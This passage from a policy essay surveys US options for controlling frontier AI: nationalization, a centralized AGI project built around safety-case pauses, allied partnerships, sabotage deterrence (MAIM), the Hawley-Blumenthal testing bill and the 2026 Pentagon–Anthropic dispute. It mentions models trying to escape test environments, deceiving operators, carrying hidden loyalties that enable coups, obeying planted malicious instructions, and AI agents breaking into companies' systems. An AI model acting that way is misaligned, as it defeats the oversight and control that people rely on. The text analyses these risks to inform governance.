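| Management | Monitoring and inspections | Permanent government liaisons, seats on the board | Government approval or appointment of executives |
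| Joint work | One-off contracts | Partnerships to build military models | Merging AI teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval before training, licences | A ban on research above a set threshold |
| Customers | Lists of major customers | Identity checks, approval of large contracts | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | Caps and permits | State ownership of major clusters |
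| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel and on working for rivals | Government employment, at the extreme by conscription |
| Shares | A minority stake | A "golden share" with a veto, or a majority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

Several of these have American precedents. Nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. In 2008 the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 it took a majority stake in General Motors.

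Cheng and Katzke separate ownership from control. They think the government mainly wants control over particular things, such as cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China. It can get that control through clearances, export rules and approval of customers, while private shareholders keep the company and its consumer business. A 10% stake would make the government a part-owner without letting it decide much. Their account therefore weakens the argument that the state must own AI to make it safe.

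Three invented scenarios illustrate the idea. In the first, rival governments lure researchers away with enormous salaries, and the United States restricts researchers' travel and posts liaisons in the companies. In the second, China pulls ahead in drone swarms, and the US government demands board seats, security clearances and more military work. In the third, a biotechnology start-up discovers an AI method that makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, and the government buys the company, employs its staff and bans similar research. The first two responses are milder and come from fear of a rival. Full nationalization occurs only in the third scenario, where the technology itself is the danger, and it applies only to the start-up, whose method the government thinks no private company should have.

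Some early readers replied that a government alarmed enough about superintelligence would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answered that officials might need three to five years to become that alarmed, and would try milder measures first. Readers also objected that inspections and contracts are too ordinary to count as nationalization. Cheng and Katzke largely accepted this. The term has a real weakness, because people who would accept an inspector might oppose anything called nationalization.

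### A design built around pauses

A government that centralized AGI development would have to prevent a catastrophe inside its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. The most important features concern who can stop the work and on what evidence.

Under this design, even a junior engineer could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, for example if the model tried to break out of its test environment. The colleague would have had no contact with the model and so could not have fallen under its influence. The engineer would send a written justification to the audit and risk teams within the hour, and a credible threat would reach the project's board within hours. The president could also order a halt. The procedure is based on Toyota's assembly lines, where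 any worker can pull a cord to stop production. Any pause longer than an hour would need more senior approval, so a saboteur would gain little by misusing the power.

The project would also stop at planned checkpoints. Its technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting, at four points:

1. before the main training begins;
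2. after the main training, before the team refines the model;
3. before staff use the model inside the project, for instance to speed up research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, and it would stop if a team could not show that its model was safe. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

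Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would create the AGI board and make its decisions binding. She suggests choosing its members much as the president chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. That board has up to five expert members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. But the Energy Department can reject its advice, so she thinks the closest precedent for the AGI board's powers is perhaps the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set binding rules for reactors. She would confine the AGI board to technical safety and leave diplomacy and military use to others. She admits that these responsibilities can't be clearly separated, since fear of losing to a rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

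A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Its members would not manage those risks, because managers have reasons to prefer low estimates. A different group would track foreign progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate a rival's lead to justify going faster. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own research. A thirtyfold acceleration could require 30 times as many hours of human review.

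Unlike private developers, a single project could set one threshold for pausing without a domestic competitor undercutting it. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models far more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to need pauses and accepts that her rules would delay AGI. This conflicts with the commission's aim of racing. If the project's founders had promised to beat China, its board would find it very hard to keep the project stopped, whatever its legal authority. The design is much more credible for a government that has already decided to accept delays.

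### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and released in July 2025, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading companies. He compares it with private projects and a purely American state project, and ranks the three from best to worst.

| Quality | Best (1) | Second (2) | Worst (3) |
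|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Unlikely to set off a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to lead to conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield's rankings are judgements, and adding them up is crude. But the allied project's ranks total 10, while the private and national projects tie at 16. The rankings give little reason to replace several companies with one national project.

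The partnership would grow in stages. Governments would first agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips. They would use the chips to train one leading model, testing it throughout, and pay for larger clusters only if the pilot went well. Next they would bring in the remaining private and national projects. They would not ban private training, but chip-makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Finally, the partners would seek agreements with adversaries, offering inspections and evidence about training runs.

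Belfield argues that the United States needs its allies. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies dominate much of the chip supply chain, and other allies have talent or cheap energy. Working with allies would also spread the cost. Leading training runs cost between $10 million and $100 million when he wrote, and if the trend continued they would cost a thousand times as much within a decade. He bases his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, which gave allies different levels of access according to what they contributed. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

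The allies would probably have no votes. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting them, because requiring consensus could paralyse the project. The allies could exert influence by complaining or threatening to leave, but neither would help much against a president determined to proceed, especially if they relied on American troops for their defence.

More partners also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield proposes keeping the clusters in the United States under American security. Staff would face intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without their phones. He expects these measures to make recruitment harder and research slower.

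### Provoking rivals

A state project could lead a rival to attack it or to start its own. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared around the turn of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid a race. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. Each side would also cut back on safety to stay ahead, which makes loss of control more likely. A government that won would hold overwhelming power over its own citizens as well as its enemies.

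Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the danger of catastrophe changes the incentives to race. Suppose each of two governments values winning at 1, neither racing at 0.6, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

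| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

At a 20% risk, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so both governments race and end up worse off than if both had held back. At a 50% risk, a government that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since a payoff of 0.25 is better than zero. A higher risk makes an agreement possible, but only if each side can check what the other is doing.

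Supporters of a project can reply that nobody can yet verify such an agreement well enough. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this objection seriously and wants a separate programme to develop verification technology, such as chips that block forbidden computations. Supporters can also reply that a large, secure lead would leave time for safety, and that fear of retaliation would deter an attack.

The second reply is weaker, because sabotage can be cheap and hard to trace. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this theory, states will disable a rival's bid for dominance, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and escalating if those fail. She advises any project to prepare for threats of nuclear strikes.

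Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten adversaries less, because an American president could not easily persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack. His argument is plausible for that kind of attack, but an alliance that controlled nearly all advanced chips and excluded China could look more threatening in the long run.

### Concentrated power

Aschenbrenner wanted a state project partly to stop a chief executive from seizing power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), but their analysis also applies to the state. People who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI that can do this work would remove that obstacle. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

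- Leaders could deploy AI that is openly loyal to them rather than to the law.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people later trust.
- A small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade or hack.

A central project makes the third route easier, because no competitor has an equally capable system to detect or resist a coup. Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that the American state already has the weapons to seize power, and that its institutions have kept it from doing so. But one safeguard he names is generals who refuse illegal orders, and an army of obedient AI systems would not need their consent. His trust in these institutions is reasonable only if they can also stop orders that AI systems could carry out without humans.

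In December 2024, Forethought, the research group where Davidson and Hadshar work, compared having one Western AGI project with having several. It tentatively concluded that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. It found the effects on racing and security less clear. A single project would end competition between American companies but might intensify the race with China. It would have fewer sites to protect and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be the obvious target for foreign spies.

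Leaving AI to private companies also concentrates power. Belfield points out that the cost of computing had already reduced the field to a handful of companies, so a central project might replace about four with one. That would still be a large change, because four rivals can expose each other's abuses and customers can switch between them. Possible remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the best models for Congress and the courts. A government could require all of these from private companies without merging them. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the crises a central project should plan for, but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of scope.

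### Knowledge, and staff who can leave

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, opposes command and control of AI development. The economic argument for his position is that central planners don't know which research will succeed. Several companies can try different methods and copy each other's successes, but a single project that chose the wrong method might not discover its mistake until a foreign rival overtook it. This objection is strongest when the goal is fast progress. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might accept or even want slower progress, though fewer independent teams could also mean fewer ideas about safety.

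A more practical difficulty with taking over an existing company is that its researchers could leave. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI lab, makes this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The government can seize chips and buildings, but much of what keeps a lab ahead is the unwritten knowledge of a small number of researchers. Many of them are already rich and care about what they work on, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Meta had hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each but had still not regained a place among the leading labs when the essay was written.

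In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a company to remove safeguards from a model. Staff stop working late, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and secret work, which slow it further. By the end the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

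That outcome depends on the company resisting. Aschenbrenner imagined a company joining willingly during an emergency, as many physicists did in the 1940s because they feared a German bomb. The scenario is also less convincing if AI takes over much of the research. As jhallard acknowledges, a lab run by 15 executives and a largely automated research department would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people, so a patient government might wait until then. But by that point, the executives would also need fewer people's consent to misuse their AI.

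### Which objections depend on secrecy and military control

The danger from concentrated power applies to any project that has the only leading AI system, whether the military or civilians run it. The argument about knowledge also applies if the project replaces competing teams instead of working alongside them. An open, civilian project could also provoke rivals if they thought it would give one alliance a decisive advantage. Staff could leave any project that the state forced on them.

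Other objections apply mainly to a secret military project. Rivals would have to guess what it was doing and might assume the worst. Its leaders could exaggerate foreign progress without outsiders correcting them. Courts and legislators would find it harder to notice preparations for a coup. Clearance rules would exclude many foreign researchers, and some other researchers would refuse to work on weapons. Belfield's partnership and Hastings-Woodhouse's board reduce some of these problems because both let more people see what the project is doing and object to it.

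But Aschenbrenner wanted a project mainly to prevent theft, which calls for fewer people and less openness. A project secret enough to satisfy him would face every objection on both lists, and opening it enough to reassure rivals and citizens would make theft easier.

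## American policy from late 2024 to 2025: competition first, catastrophic risk in Congress

The proposals for a state project had little immediate effect in Washington. In October 2024 the Biden administration was still citing both catastrophic risk and competitive advantage as reasons for state involvement in AI. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, relied mainly on competitive advantage. Two senators made the most direct attempt that year to deal with catastrophic risk.

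### Both rationales in one memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told the national security agencies how to develop, use and test AI. The memorandum warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors, and that AI could do harm through deliberate misuse, or through accidents if it lacked sufficient protections.

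They reconciled the two concerns by arguing that American leadership makes other countries safer too, because it helps like-minded countries limit misuse and accidents. But they did not say how much of their lead they would give up for safety, as was also the case with the chip controls of 2022.

To protect the lead, Biden told agencies to bring foreign AI experts into the country faster, simplify permits for data centres and their power supply, and find the points where foreign states could disrupt the AI supply chain. He also told several agencies to test models for dangerous abilities.

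| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Test at least two frontier models before release, for help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and for malicious behaviour by the model itself | 180 days |
| National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department | Develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
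| Energy and Homeland Security Departments, with the institute | Plan classified tests for biological and chemical threats | 210 days |

Companies did not have to take part in the institute's tests. If officials found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute could tell the developer and recommend precautions, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release. Biden left office 88 days after signing, so every deadline in the table fell under his successor. But the institute had moved faster than the memorandum required. By December 2024 it had tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model jointly with UK AISI and published the results.

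### The turn of 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's 2023 executive order, Donald Trump signed another that made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best, which made it easier to argue that America's lead was in danger.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at the Paris AI summit in February, saying that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He advised governments to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect the company, not the public. Critics of the extinction warnings had made the same argument in 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to.

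In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept the institute's voluntary testing of American models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign models and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In September CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Lutnick used the finding to argue against relying on Chinese AI.

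The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. Most of its recommendations were about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. It also encouraged companies to publish their models' weights. Still, officials acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and they wanted CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers.

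The plan's strongest safety measure was in biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the customer and the order, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers. Such screening is one of the narrow measures Bostrom had suggested for a vulnerable world, and it works whether or not an attacker uses AI. Its main gap is that a privately funded buyer could still use a careless supplier.

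The plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI models, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot easily use systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. The 2021 security commission had given much the same reason for wanting reliable AI.

The administration's chip policy fitted poorly with its talk of dominance. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. Chip exports bring revenue to American companies but help Chinese developers catch up. The advantage rationale can therefore contradict itself when commercial and military advantage require different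 policies.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department would use the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories to train models on the government's scientific data, and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories. It had 270 days to show that the system worked on at least one scientific problem. Within a month the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

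The mission is direct participation in AI development, because the state would train and run models itself. Trump's order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and described the country as in a race for global technology dominance. But the mission is much more modest than the AGI project that a congressional commission had recommended a year earlier. It covers fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology, and leaves companies to develop frontier models.

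The order called for security measures, such as vetting users and protecting data, but did not present the mission as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Competition with rivals made the mission sound urgent, but some of its benefits don't depend on it. A cheaper fusion reactor, for example, would be worth having anyway. The mission may also create some danger, because robotic laboratories could do some of the manual work that still makes it hard for a novice to produce a biological weapon.

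### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to address the risk of superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. Two years earlier, the same senators had proposed a body to license AI. Under the new bill, the government would gather evidence first, and Congress would decide later whether to require licences.

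The bill would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Updating the threshold would therefore be almost as hard as passing a new law. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods triple the effect of computing power each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power, and the bill would not cover the new model.

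The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their models' code, weights and training data. Testers would look for signs that a model could escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an enemy build weapons. They would try to get around the model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those real attackers might use, and give the developer a formal report of the risks they found.

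The bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, for refusing to take part or for releasing a model without taking part. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, more than twice the $140 million that a training run at the threshold might have cost in 2023.

But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the testers found it dangerous, and the department could only recommend precautions. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to wait for the results. The ban on release covers only access by outsiders, so a company could keep using a model internally while the department examined it.

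The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, since it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that answered in French after a user asked for English might qualify. The broad definition does little harm while officials are only collecting data, but the totals would be a poor measure of the danger unless testers separated trivial failures from serious ones.

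The energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it every year after that. The plan would have to cover standards, licences, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and the chance of models escaping human oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill also requires the programme to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Congress would have to pass another law to nationalize anything, but the clause is unusually explicit about risk as a reason for public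 ownership. The commission of 2024 wanted a state programme in order to reach AGI first, while Hawley and Blumenthal mention ownership as a possible way to stop superintelligence or keep it under control.

The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and knows how to handle classified tests. But it also runs the Genesis Mission, so it would judge AI's dangers while promoting its use and working with the companies it tested. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. The department would also hold copies of several companies' most valuable models, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

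The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no later action as of June 2026. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer. They asked for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

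Hawley has not endorsed the most alarming predictions. In late September 2026 he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he announced another bill to make companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed AI agents (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Liability would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary damage, such as a crashed hospital system, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because of the judgment-proof problem.

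Other members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and would generally require developers to follow its recommendations before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Trump's executive order of June 2026, by contrast, made early government access to models voluntary.

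S. 2938 had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in Congress on what a final AI safety law should contain. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, could veto any bill that passes.

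### State laws

States acted while Congress debated. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators took up frontier safety in 2026 with SB 315. These measures are all weaker than SB 1047,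 which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

State laws can affect the whole country because developers usually don't want a different safety plan for each state. This is also why the industry and the White House have tried to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A year later, Congress had still not settled whether to override state laws. Lau and colleagues describe a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could keep experimenting with stricter rules.

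### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could stop a foreign government from building superintelligence, which American laws, state or federal, cannot do. Schmidt had chaired the security commission of 2021, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They also proposed measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces.

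"Superintelligence Strategy" called its theory of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to superintelligence, it might succeed and dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome could threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has a strong reason to disable the project before it finishes. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence first.

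Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI. They thought China would notice the huge data centres and would not wait for the United States to win. They suggested that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and consider allowing inspections. In this theory the two rationales support the same policy, because each state restrains its rivals to protect its own position, and this slows progress towards a technology that might escape everyone's control.

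*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of the conditions the idea depends on. A state must be able to see what its rivals are doing and stop them before they gain a decisive advantage. This may be possible today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large buildings. It would become harder if training needed fewer chips, or if AI accelerated research so much that a project went from ordinary to decisive in weeks.

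The threat of sabotage also requires a project's defences to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but weak enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage it. That level of security may not exist, and even if it does, a government could not easily choose to stay at it. If the secure facility that Aschenbrenner wanted worked, it would weaken the threat of sabotage.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much deterrence depends on detection. Suppose a government values winning at 1, mutual restraint at 0.6, having its secret project sabotaged by a rival at 0.3, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. Leaving aside accidents, starting the project is worth 1 − 0.7p, where p is the chance of sabotage, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if p is above 57%. If the completed project would also carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of sabotage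 is enough. Deterrence therefore works better on governments that already fear the technology, even though they need it least.

The rival also has to be willing to attack. Suppose it values a war at −1, and successful sabotage would restore mutual restraint. If the rival is certain the project will succeed, attacking makes sense only when the chance of starting a war is below 37.5%. If it thinks the project has only a 10% chance of success, and that a failed project would not harm it, the chance of war has to be below 3.75%. The rival is likely to be most uncertain early on, when sabotage would be easiest. By the time it is sure, it might need a large attack to stop the project.

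The comparison with nuclear deterrence is therefore weak. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first on the basis of intelligence that may be wrong. Sabotage of nuclear programmes is a closer comparison. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but both countries continued their programmes, Iraq in greater secrecy. Neither attack led to a major war, though Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks has replied to critics that deterrence does not need a perfectly clear red line, and that the alternatives are worse. The second point is fair if the alternative is an open race, but weaker if governments could agree on inspections.

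### Halting AI or winning the race

Barnett and Scher work on policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for much longer than most. They think building it soon would by default lead to loss of control and probably extinction, and they compare four ways governments might respond.

In the scenario they prefer, governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They could then agree on a halt to frontier development, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. In a US national project, the government races to build superintelligence and uses it to establish control over AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves development to lightly regulated companies, as in 2025. The threat of sabotage is a version of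 MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They accept that a national project would limit the spread of dangerous models and could impose safeguards centrally. They object mainly that it would not have enough time to make superintelligence safe. They think researchers barely understand the goals that models acquire in training and may need decades to learn how to shape them, while a project trying to beat China might have only months.

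A national project would also have to succeed at five difficult things: staying well ahead, avoiding sabotage and war, keeping its models from spreading, controlling an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and turning its technical lead into stable control over other countries. If each had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the project would have only a 33% chance of achieving all five. The rating for a lasting bad regime is high because of the power a successful project would give one government.

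A halt would also require governments to agree that the danger is serious, monitor chips, detect secret projects, punish violations and eventually decide when to start again. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there was not enough political will for a halt in 2025, that it is not a complete strategy, and that authoritarian governments could abuse an Off Switch. But in their table they seem to rate a halt as if governments had already established it, while counting the difficulties of a national project against that project. A failed attempt at a halt could leave the world with secret programmes and a much less visible race.

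The comparison also depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might accept a well-run national project, because decades without AI's benefits would be a great loss. But if someone thinks loss of control is the default outcome, they would see no benefit in winning the race, because the winner would lose control too. Barnett and Scher do not try to prove their estimate in this work and refer readers to earlier arguments.

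They make a stronger case for building the Off Switch than for using it. A government does not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to want the ability to find and shut down a terrorist's AI project, or to respond to an AI system that has escaped its developer. Some of the same tools, such as chip tracking and safeguards against model theft, would also help a national AI project. But these tools would be much less useful for a halt if the United States built them alone, because China would have no reason to trust a system that only Washington could inspect or switch on.

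## January to June 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the export order against a released model

In the first half of 2026, the American government twice used its powers against Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In February, Pentagon officials told the company to drop its limits on how the armed forces could use its AI, and when it refused, they tried to shut it out of military work. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them for all users. Between the disputes, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let officials test their models before release. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so in both disputes officials relied on laws written for other purposes.

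### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had also cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Neither side disputed these facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

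The terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits depended on the department keeping its promises, because Anthropic could not see directly how it used the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

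In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove vital but considered current models too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the department on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted.

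### The ultimatum

Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest it was unsafe. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

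Biden had used the Defense Production Act only to demand information from AI developers, so Hegseth's threat went much further. It is uncertain whether the law allowed what he wanted. Under the regulations, a supplier can reject even a priority government order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms. Officials could have replied that they were ordering the same product and only removing some of the contract's wording. Their position would have been much weaker if they had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, because a model that behaves differently is arguably a new product. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

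Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that its maker endangered it. Judge Lin later made the same point. The threats are only partly contradictory, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the government depends heavily on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that the department had become dependent on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation", as Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports. But the remedies do conflict, because a government that thinks a company might sabotage its software has no good reason to compel the company to supply more of it.

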